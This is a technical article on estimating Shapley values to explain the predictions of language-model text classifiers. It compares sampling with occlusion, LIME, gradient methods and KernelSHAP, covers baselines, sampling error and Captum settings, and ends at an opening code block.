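# Shapley value sampling for explaining language models: its cost, its accuracy, and why gradient methods can do better

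## Shapley values and the other ways to score the words of a text

A Shapley explanation accounts for a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's score is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the tokens could be added one by one. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Researchers later applied it to language models by treating the tokens as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

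Shapley values have guarantees that few other scoring methods can match, but they take too much computation to calculate exactly for most texts. People instead estimate them from a random sample of the orders in which words can be added, which still takes many runs of the model. Some other methods need only one forward and one backward run, and *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found that methods of this kind tracked the behaviour of text classifiers better than Shapley value sampling did.

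Word scores can expose faults that are not apparent from a classifier's accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The scores for one post showed that the prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such an explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one prediction on one text, and a word that matters a great deal there may matter little elsewhere.

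### Coalitions and the formula

Let $N$ be the set of all $L$ tokens in a text. A coalition $S$ is any subset of these tokens that stays in place while the others are removed. A value function $v$ gives each coalition a number, usually the model's probability for one class when only those tokens are present. Most models cannot process an input with missing tokens, so each removed token is replaced with a baseline. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses the padding token, which normally fills out texts of different lengths to the same size. Other choices are a mask token or a vector of zeros. The marginal contribution of token $i$ to coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

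The Shapley value of token $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to every coalition that lacks it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction in the formula, which weights each set $S$, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the $L$ tokens are shuffled at random, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore also the average amount by which the value changes when $i$ is added, taken over all $L!$ orders of adding the tokens one at a time.

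The Shapley formula guarantees four properties. *Efficiency* means that the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the value of the full text and the value of the empty one. *Symmetry* means that two tokens get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition. The *null player* property means that a token that never changes the value gets a score of zero. *Linearity* means that averaging the outputs of two models also averages their scores.

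No other rule satisfies all four. Any value function, once shifted so that the empty text is worth zero, is a weighted sum of simple games, each worth 1 if every token in some group is present and 0 otherwise. In each game, the null player rule gives tokens outside the group a score of zero, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among those inside. By linearity, a token's score for the whole function is the weighted sum of its scores in these games. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula from different conditions. The most useful of them is consistency, which requires that a token's score not fall if the model changes so that the token's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition.

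These guarantees apply to the arithmetic that turns values into scores, but they don't justify the values themselves. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second 1, even though the model and its prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that anyone who reports such scores should also report the value function and baseline, which seems right.

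Shapley values are also harder to apply to language models that write free text, because the output is not a class probability and often varies from run to run. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) score each coalition by how similar its output is to the output for the full prompt. They proved that efficiency is not guaranteed if the model generates a new random output each time it evaluates a coalition. Storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it restores the guarantee. The empty prompt is a valid input with its own value, so the scores add up to the change from that value to the value of the full prompt, as they do for a classifier.

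### Three words worked in full

Suppose we give a sentiment classifier the text "not very good", and the value is the probability it assigns to the class "positive". The numbers are invented, but they are what one would expect from a reasonable classifier.

| Tokens present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| very | 0.50 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not, very | 0.40 |
| not, good | 0.20 |
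| very, good | 0.96 |
| not, very, good | 0.10 |

Three tokens have six orders. In the order "good, not, very", for instance, "good" lifts the value from 0.50 to 0.90, "not" drops it to 0.20, and "very" takes it down to 0.10. All six give:

| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| not, good, very | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| very, not, good | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
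| very, good, not | −0.86 | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| good, not, very | −0.70 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| good, very, not | −0.86 | +0.06 | +0.40 |
| **Average** | **−0.453** | **−0.023** | **+0.077** |

Every row sums to −0.40 because every order starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.10. The averages therefore also sum to −0.40, which is the efficiency guarantee.

Occlusion is the simplest rival. It scores a token by taking it alone out of the full text and recording the change:

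$$\text{occlusion}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering part of an image and observing the classifier's output. The same method gives the word "good" a score of 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. Its Shapley value is +0.077, so the two scores have opposite signs.

Both methods are correct, but they treat the joint effects of words differently, as splitting the example into the simple games from the uniqueness proof shows. "Good" by itself is worth +0.40 and "not" by itself −0.10. The pair "not" and "good" adds a further −0.60, "very" and "good" +0.06, and all three together −0.16. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the words involved, so "good" gets 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.03 − 0.053 = +0.077. Occlusion gives each word the full amount of every joint effect it takes part in, so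 "good" gets 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.30.

Occlusion is the right tool for finding out what would happen if a particular word were missing from a sentence. Its scores cannot be used to divide the total change among the words, as Shapley values can, because they count joint effects several times. Here the occlusion scores are −0.86 for "not", −0.10 for "very" and −0.30 for "good", which add up to −1.26, while the actual change is −0.40.

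### Why exact computation fails

A text of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ coalitions, which is why three tokens made eight. The exact formula needs the value of every coalition, and computing each value takes one forward pass (one run of the model on one input). At a thousand forward passes per second, this takes about 17 minutes for 20 tokens, 12 days for 30, and 36,000 years for 50. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. The movie reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used average 835 tokens, and for a review of that length the number of coalitions has 252 digits.

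Yang and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general. Computer scientists know of no efficient exact method for NP-hard problems and doubt that one exists. Efficient exact methods do exist for special models such as decision trees, but neural language models have no comparable structure to exploit. The remaining options are to sample orders or coalitions, or to use a different kind of score.

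### LIME: fitting a line to the coalitions

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, also scores words by removing them. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. The fit weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's cosine distance from the original text and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies closer to the original count more. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero coefficient, so that a person can take in the result. Each word's score is its coefficient, which is positive if the word supports the class and negative if it counts against it.

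The scores depend heavily on those weights. If all eight coalitions of "not very good" get equal weight, with no cap on words, the fit gives −0.44, −0.01 and +0.09. These are close to the Shapley values, though they sum to −0.36 instead of −0.40. If the weights instead fall off so steeply that only the full text and the copies with one word missing matter, a linear formula with a constant term can match those four points exactly, and its coefficients are the occlusion scores. The score for "good" changes sign between these two settings, so its sign depends on a parameter that most users leave at its default.

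Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not generally produce Shapley values. They also derived the only weighting that does. KernelSHAP uses this weighting to estimate Shapley values and is the main alternative to sampling orders.

### Scores from gradients

Gradient methods score the words of a text without removing any of them. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers (often several hundred), and the rest of the model is a smooth or nearly smooth function of these embeddings. We can therefore take the gradient $g_i=\partial f/\partial e_i$, also a vector of $d$ numbers, which measures how fast the output $f$ for a class changes as the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ changes. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every token.

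The plain gradient, or saliency, uses $g_i$ unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced it for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arguing from linear models. In a linear model, the size of a coefficient shows how much its input matters, and near any input a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are the gradient. This approximation may fail for larger changes to the input. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a lecture at the University of Washington, stress that a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes and need not reflect what happens when a feature disappears.

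Input times gradient moves a step towards removal. Its score is

$$e_i\cdot g_i=\sum_{k=1}^{d}e_{ik}\,g_{ik}$$

where $k$ runs over the coordinates of the embedding. If the model were exactly linear, this would be the change in output from setting the token's embedding to zero and comparing before with after, in other words occlusion with a zero baseline. For a real network it is an approximation to that, and a poor one wherever the function bends a lot between the embedding and zero.

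Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass through rectified units, which many networks contain. These units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the signal stops at any unit whose forward input was negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced a stricter rule, set out in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), under which the signal also stops wherever it is negative. If $h$ is the unit's forward input and $r$ is the signal arriving from above, the unit passes down $r$ when $h>0$ and $r>0$, and 0 otherwise. The rule produces cleaner pictures from image networks, but it also discards evidence against the class, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model's output.

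Integrated gradients address a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives the input no credit, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. A confident classifier can sit on just such a plateau. Their remedy is to walk in a straight line from a baseline $e'$ to the actual embeddings $e$, collecting gradients on the way:

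$$\text{IG}_{ik}=(e_{ik}-e'_{ik})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Summed over all tokens and coordinates, the scores should equal the output at the text minus the output at the baseline. This is the efficiency property again, and if the sum is off, the program needs more points. For text, they recommend the zero vector as the baseline. It corresponds to no actual word, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance.

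Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a guarantee but can give different scores, so integrated gradients are not simply a faster way to compute Shapley values. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

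### From a vector to one score

All the gradient methods give $d$ numbers per token, but the reader wants one. Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem with the three colour channels of a pixel, and kept the largest magnitude. For text, Atanasova and colleagues used the two most common solutions, the mean of the numbers and their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

The choice between the mean and the L2 norm can reverse a ranking. Suppose one token has the vector (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) and another has (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The second token ranks higher by mean (0.02 against 0) but far lower by L2 norm (0.04 against 0.45), because large entries of opposite sign cancel in the mean. The norm keeps their size but loses the sign, so "not" and "good" may both score high with no indication that they affect the output in opposite directions.

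The sign of a mean is only sometimes informative. For input times gradient, the mean is the sum above divided by $d$, so a positive score still indicates that shrinking the embedding slightly would lower the class's output. The mean of a plain gradient shows how the output would change if every coordinate of the embedding rose by the same small amount, a direction with no particular meaning in language.

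| Method | Score for token $i$ | Does the sign separate evidence for and against? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | average marginal contribution over all orders | yes |
| Occlusion | change when $i$ alone leaves the full text | yes |
| LIME | coefficient in a weighted linear fit | yes |
| Plain gradient | mean or L2 norm of $g_i$ | no |
| Input times gradient | mean or L2 norm of the products $e_{ik}g_{ik}$ | with the mean, approximately; with the norm, no |
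| Guided backpropagation | mean or L2 norm of the altered gradient | no |
| Integrated gradients | sum, mean or L2 norm of $\text{IG}_{ik}$ | with the sum or mean, yes; with the norm, no |

### Faithfulness and agreement with people

These methods often disagree, so we need a way to tell which scores are better. One way is to have annotators mark the words that justify a label, then measure how well the highest-scoring words match the marks. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model relied on. The two can differ greatly, as the newsgroup classifier shows. No annotator would mark "Posting" as a sign of atheism, so the explanation that exposed the classifier's fault would match the annotators' marks poorly. Atanasova and colleagues keep the two measures separate for this reason.

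The usual measure of faithfulness for text is the deletion test, which masks a growing share of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and tracks how the model's performance falls. If the scores are faithful, performance drops early because the tokens the model relies on most are masked first. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% across a whole dataset, and summarize the results as the area under the resulting curve. They also run the test with random scores as a baseline, since a method that does no better than random hasn't identified which tokens matter.

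In the running example, the classifier labels "not very good" as "negative" with probability 0.90, so the test uses the scores for "negative", which are the earlier scores with their signs reversed. Shapley values and occlusion both rank "not" first, and masking it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.04. The Shapley order masks "very" next, which leaves "good" and a probability of 0.10. Occlusion masks "good" next, which leaves "very" and a probability of 0.50. With every word masked, the probability is 0.50 for both. The area under the probability curve, where lower is better, is 0.28 for the Shapley order, 0.41 for occlusion, and 0.63 for a bad order that masks "good", then "very", then "not". This is a single invented sentence, so the result doesn't show which method is better in general.

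The deletion test has a known weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised about the image version. A partly masked input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may drop for that reason rather than because an important part is missing. Shapley sampling, occlusion and LIME compute their scores by running the model on the same kind of damaged text. This might give them an advantage in a deletion test over gradient methods, which never mask a word.

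## How to run a Shapley sampling estimate on a text

Before sampling any orderings, an analyst has to decide which pieces of the text to score, what replaces a missing piece, and which model output to explain. These decisions define the value function. More sampling can't fix a poor choice, because it only brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the chosen function.

### Tokens, words or sentences

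Tokens can be too small a unit to remove, although they are the obvious choice because the model takes them as input. Tokenizers split rare words into fragments that mean little to a reader, and removing one fragment can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Masking the "5" may leave "Age: 0", so the model responds to an age of 0 instead of a missing age. The method therefore removes the field's name and number together.

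Whole words can be scored by adding up the scores of their tokens, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does for a classifier of unsafe prompts, or by removing and restoring all the tokens of a word together. The two methods give different results in the running example, "not very good", if "not very" is treated as one unit and "good" as the other. There are then only two orders. "Not very" takes the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.40 when it comes first and from 0.90 to 0.10 when it comes second, which averages −0.45. "Good" gets +0.40 when it comes first and −0.30 when it comes second, which averages +0.05. Scoring "not" and "very" separately and adding their scores gives −0.477, with +0.077 for "good". The results differ because separate scoring includes coalitions such as "very good" and "not good", which never occur when "not" and "very" move together.

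Larger units also take less compute, because each order takes one forward pass per unit. A document of 800 tokens in 40 sentences needs 800 passes per order with tokens as the units and 40 with sentences. However, a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. For a single sentence or a short review, words are usually the best compromise. When a text has a known structure, an analyst can also pick the units by hand. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) splits a statement about a company's results into phrases such as "strong", "earnings" and "for this quarter".

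### What stands in for a missing piece

A baseline should carry no information about the class, and it is hard to know whether a given one does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows that the common choice of zero can be arbitrary, using a linear model with a person's sex among its inputs. With a zero baseline, a man's sex gets a score of 0 if the data encode male as 0, but −10 if they encode male as 1 and the model's coefficients are adjusted to keep the prediction the same. The score changes because it measures the difference from whatever zero stands for.

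For text, the usual baselines are the padding token and the mask token. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares them by giving a model inputs made up entirely of one or the other. The output was 0.07 for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. For a single token, the outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. The paper treats an output near zero as the sign of a neutral baseline, so it prefers the mask token. Its explanation is that models are trained to replace a mask with any word, while the padding token's embedding may drift in unintended ways.

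That argument covers only models trained to fill in masked words, and most models that generate text have no mask token. A raw output near zero is also the wrong target if the value is a probability, because a balanced two-class classifier should give about 0.5 for a neutral input. The check is still easy to repeat on any model, since it takes one forward pass, whose output the sampling procedure needs anyway.

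You can also average over many replacements instead of choosing one. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) replaces a word with a range of plausible words and averages the model's predictions. Replacing words with zeros often gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to", and the averaged version did better in a deletion test. The paper attributes the problem to unnatural inputs, which any fixed replacement can produce. However, averaging over $B$ replacements requires $B$ forward passes for each coalition, as Sankaran (2026) points out in the course notes *SHAP Computation*.

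Chen and Guo write a neutral sentence for each text instead. They paired a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter with a baseline about the company reporting a financial statement for the year. They used FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, and took the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative" as the output, which was 0.94 for the original and −0.04 for the baseline. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98. The words "the company reported" scored zero because they were the same in both sentences and so could not change the output.

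This keeps uninteresting words out of the calculation, and it also works for the special markers that many models expect at the start and end of a text. Writing a baseline by hand takes too long for thousands of reviews, so the mask or padding token is more practical there. It makes sense to repeat a few explanations with the other token. If the top words change, the scores depend on the baseline at least as much as on the text.

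### Which output to explain

A classifier computes a probability for each class from raw scores called logits. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the class in question. The value can be measured on either the probability scale or the logit scale.

Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds, but they compress changes near 0 and 1. Adding "very" to "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.96, and adding it to "not good" lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.10. The drop is larger than the rise in probability (0.10 against 0.06) but smaller in log-odds (0.81 against 0.98). The Shapley values of the three words in log-odds are −2.59 for "not", −0.11 for "very" and +0.50 for "good". Their signs and ranking match those for probabilities here, but may not in a longer text.

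The documentation of SHAP, the Python library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, describes log-odds as more naturally additive than probabilities. This favours log-odds for Shapley values, which split a total into a sum. Log-odds also suit a very confident classifier, whose probability may barely change when a word is removed. Probability is the better choice if the explanation is for someone who acts on it, such as a moderator who reviews everything above 0.8. For models that generate text, *TextGenSHAP* (2023) discusses a similar choice between the probability of an output and its logarithm.

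The analyst also has to choose which class's probability to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, usually explain the class the model predicted, to show why it made that prediction. The gold class, or correct label, is more useful for studying errors, because its scores show which words lowered the probability of the right answer. With two classes, the choice only flips the signs of the scores, since the two probabilities add up to 1, but with three or more it can also change how the words rank by absolute score.

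To show why a model preferred one class to another, Chen and Guo explain the difference between the two classes' probabilities. By linearity, each word's score is then its score for one class minus its score for the other. A fixed class is best for comparing scores across texts. The prompt-safety study always explains the probability of "unsafe", then labels every word that scores above a single threshold as unsafe. Using one threshold would make no sense if the explained class varied from prompt to prompt.

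### Permutation sampling, step by step

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed estimating Shapley values from random orders of the players. For a text of $L$ tokens, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the tokens into a random order.
2. Start from the baseline text, with every token missing, and record its value $v(\varnothing)$.
3. Put the tokens back one at a time in the shuffled order. Run the model after each one, and credit that token with the change in value.
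4. Repeat with new orders until there are $m$ of them. A token's score is the average of its $m$ credits.

The shuffle only decides when each token returns. Every token goes back to its original position, so the model never reads the words in scrambled order. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ are the orders and $P_i(\pi_j)$ is the set of tokens that come before token $i$ in order $\pi_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(v\bigl(P_i(\pi_j)\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P_i(\pi_j)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

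The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so an estimate from random orders is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. It is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as $m$ grows.

For any text, the credits within one order add up to the full change in output, as they did in every row of the table of six orders. Write $S_k$ for the first $k$ tokens in the order, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_L$ is the whole text. The sum of the credits is

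$$\bigl(v(S_1)-v(S_0)\bigr)+\bigl(v(S_2)-v(S_1)\bigr)+\dots+\bigl(v(S_L)-v(S_{L-1})\bigr)=v(S_L)-v(S_0)$$

Each value in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. Averaging the scores over several orders doesn't change their sum. Checking the sum is a useful test for bugs, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a run on "not very good" draws only two orders, "not, very, good" and "very, not, good". The scores are −0.10, 0.00 and −0.30, which add up to the correct total of −0.40. But "good" appears to be the main evidence against a positive review, even though its true Shapley value is positive.

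Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to classifiers, but they estimate each feature separately. For every sample, they draw a new order and a random set of replacement values, then run the model with and without the feature. This takes two forward passes per credit. Walking through a whole order takes about one, because the value after adding one token is also the value before adding the next. Separate estimates also add up to the full difference only on average, but they let an analyst take more samples for the features whose credits vary most.

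### How far off 25 orders can be

The credits of a token vary from order to order, and this variation sets the error of the estimate. Let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be the credits of one token in $m$ independent orders, each with mean $\phi$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent quantities add, so their sum has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$. Hence

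$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)=\frac{m\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many orders, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

In the running example, the credits of "good" have a standard deviation of 0.346 around their mean of 0.077. With 25 orders, the standard error is 0.346/5 = 0.069, nearly as large as the mean, so about one run in eight will give "good" a negative score. The credits of "not" vary about as much, with a standard error of 0.071, but its Shapley value of −0.453 is more than six standard errors from zero, so a run is very unlikely to get its sign wrong.

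| Orders | Standard error for "good" | Share of runs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 | 1 in 2 |
| 25 | 0.069 | about 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 0.035 | about 1 in 75 |
| 400 | 0.017 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

A three-word text doesn't need sampling, since eight forward passes give the exact answer. But the example shows which words are hard to estimate accurately in a longer text. "Good" is strong evidence for the class in some contexts and against it in others, so its credits are large and mostly cancel. A word like that needs many sampled orders, even though its final score is small.

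The errors of different words are also correlated. Every order's credits add up to −0.40, so an order that gives "good" a high credit must give the other words lower ones. Across the six orders, the credits of "good" and "not" have a correlation of −0.99. The gap between their scores is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.14 for 25 orders. Treating the two errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.10, which is too small. To test whether one word outranks another, it is safer to take the difference between their credits within each order and compute the standard error of the mean difference.

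In practice $\sigma$ is unknown, but you can estimate it from the spread of the sampled credits. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For "good" after 25 orders, an interval centred on the true value would run from −0.06 to 0.21.

Turning the formula around shows how many orders a given precision needs. For an error below $e$ with a confidence level whose normal quantile is $z$,

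$$m=\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

A credit measured in probability lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that in this worst case, they would need about 65,000 samples per feature to bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. The variances they measured were much lower. Across their 23 data sets, which were tables rather than texts, the largest feature variance in each set ranged from 0.03 to 0.44. The variance for "good" is 0.12, which would require about 7,900 samples for the same accuracy. They also found that models that had learned little were the easiest to explain, because their output hardly changes with the features present.

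The formula for $m$ doesn't contain the length of the text, but each order takes $L$ forward passes, so the total number of passes still grows with length. Long texts often need a smaller error as well. The total change in probability can't exceed 1, so the signed scores of 100 tokens average at most 0.01 each. If a token's credits have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 25 orders leave a standard error of 0.02, twice that maximum average.

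### KernelSHAP: sampling coalitions instead of orders

KernelSHAP obtains all the scores at once from a linear regression like LIME's, with the value of the empty text as the constant term. The fit gives the exact Shapley values if it includes all the coalitions and weights each coalition $S$, other than the empty and the full one, by

$$w(S)=\frac{L-1}{\binom{L}{|S|}\,|S|\,(L-|S|)}$$

The denominator is zero for the empty text and the full text, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match $v$ exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee note that this forces the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

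With three tokens, all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, and the regression can be done by hand. We first subtract 0.50, the value of the empty text, from each coalition's value. Then, for each word, we add up the results for the coalitions that contain it. The totals are −0.50 for "not", 0.36 for "very" and 0.56 for "good", and their average is 0.14. The best fit gives each word a third of the full change of −0.40, plus half the difference between its total and the average. For "good" this is −0.133 + 0.210 = +0.077. The same calculation gives −0.453 for "not" and −0.023 for "very". These are the same Shapley values as in the table of six orders, but the regression does not use the orders.

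A long text has too many coalitions to include them all, so KernelSHAP draws $n$ of them at random, with probability proportional to $w$, and solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-v(S_j)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

This formula has no weights because the program already samples coalitions in proportion to them. It first picks a coalition size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(L-k))$, then picks $k$ tokens at random. This favours very small and very large coalitions. For a text of 100 tokens, about one draw in five has either a single token present or a single token missing, while only about one in 260 has exactly 50 tokens present.

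Sankaran's notes use a simpler scheme that flips a coin for each feature and then applies the weights in the regression. This works well for the five features in his example but would be wasteful on 100 tokens, because about 96% of the coalitions would contain between 40 and 60 tokens, where the weights are lowest. The notes also impose the sum constraint simply, by replacing the last score with the required total minus all the others and fitting the rest.

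An order is a chain of coalitions, each containing the one before, and the regression can reproduce its credits. Suppose the sample contains only "good" and "not good". The fitted scores must sum to +0.40 for "good", −0.30 for "not good" and −0.40 for all three words. The scores are therefore +0.40 for "good", −0.70 for "not" and −0.10 for "very", which are the credits from the order "good, not, very". KernelSHAP doesn't require the coalitions to form a chain, so a computer can evaluate them all in parallel.

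Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the KernelSHAP estimate converges to the Shapley values as $n$ grows, but could not establish whether it is unbiased for a fixed $n$. They therefore built a second version that is provably unbiased and whose variance falls as $1/n$, as it does when sampling orders. In 250 runs on one prediction from a census data set, almost all of the error in both versions came from variance. Covert and Lee recommend the original version because it had virtually no bias and much lower variance.

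Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling did for similar accuracy. They compared it with sampling that estimates each feature separately, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm. They did not compare it with sampling that goes through a whole ordering of the tokens and scores each one along the way.

### What "25 samples" means

A sample is one ordering of the tokens in permutation sampling and one coalition in KernelSHAP. On a text of $L$ tokens, 25 samples therefore take about $25L$ forward passes in permutation sampling and 25 in KernelSHAP. Yang and colleagues label these settings SVS-25 and KS-25. Despite the matching number, SVS-25 runs the model about 100 times as often as KS-25 on a text of 100 tokens.

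Other implementations count in still other ways. The table gives the forward passes for "25 samples" on 100 tokens, with a single baseline.

| Implementation | One sample is | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling in Captum | one order of all the tokens | 2,501 |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | one pair of runs for one token | 5,000 |
| Permutation method in the SHAP library | one order, run forwards and then in reverse | 5,050 |
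| KernelSHAP in Captum | one coalition | 25 |

With only 25 coalitions, KernelSHAP can't produce a unique answer for most texts. Its regression has one unknown per token, minus one because the scores must add up to a fixed total. It needs at least as many coalitions as unknowns, so a 100-token text needs at least 99. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly, and the software has to pick one by a rule that has nothing to do with the model.

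The SHAP library avoids this with a much larger default of $2L+2048$ runs, or 2,248 for 100 tokens. However, since version 0.47, its KernelSHAP keeps only ten features by default. In a 100-token review, this setting will give up to 90 tokens a score of exactly zero, even if they affected the model's output. Anyone who needs a full ranking has to change the regularization option.

A fair comparison between methods should therefore give each the same number of forward passes. If a paper reports only a "number of samples", the reader has to work out what that number means.

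### Running it in Captum

Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, implements permutation sampling in its class `ShapleyValueSampling`. The class runs the model once on the baseline. Then, for each random order of the text's tokens, it copies them into the baseline one by one, runs the model after each, and adds the change in output to that token's total. Finally, it divides each total by the number of orders.

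Captum samples 25 orders by default (`n_samples`). For a text with $F$ features and $b$ perturbed texts per call, this takes $25\lceil F/b\rceil+1$ calls to the model. Captum sets $b$ (`perturbations_per_eval`) to 1 by default, so a 100-token text takes 2,501 calls and leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Setting $b$ to 32 reduces this to 101 calls, though the model still processes 2,501 texts. Because a batch never spans two orders, raising $b$ above $F$ has no further effect.

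If the user gives no baseline, Captum uses zero. A language model's input is usually a list of token numbers, so zero means the token numbered 0. In BERT's vocabulary that is the padding token, which happens to be a reasonable baseline. In GPT-2's vocabulary it is an exclamation mark, so a run with the default settings compares the text with a row of exclamation marks. Captum doesn't warn about this, so it is best to set the baseline explicitly.

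A mistake that wastes more compute comes from how Captum counts features. According to Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page, every number in the input is a feature unless the user groups them. With token IDs as input, this gives one feature per token, as it should. Some users pass in embeddings instead, for example to use a vector of zeros as the baseline. If each embedding has 768 numbers, a 100-token text has 76,800 features, and 25 orders take 1.92 million forward passes. The scores also apply to single embedding coordinates, which mean nothing to a reader.

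A feature mask solves this problem by assigning each number in the input to a group. All 768 numbers of the first token get index 0, those of the second token get index 1, and so on. The mask can also group the tokens of a word or a sentence. Captum returns a group's full score at every position in the group, so the user needs to read only one position. Summing over the 768 coordinates would make each token's score 768 times too large, and if the groups are words, summing over all their positions would inflate the scores of words with more tokens by a larger factor.

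Captum explains whatever number the model function returns. Classifiers usually return logits, so anyone who wants to explain probabilities has to convert the logits inside that function. The user also has to specify which class to explain, because Captum doesn't default to the predicted one.

Captum returns only the averages, without standard errors, and discards the individual credits along the way. A simple workaround is to ask for one order at a time and keep the results. The following code does this for a BERT-style classifier, with the padding token as the baseline:

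```python
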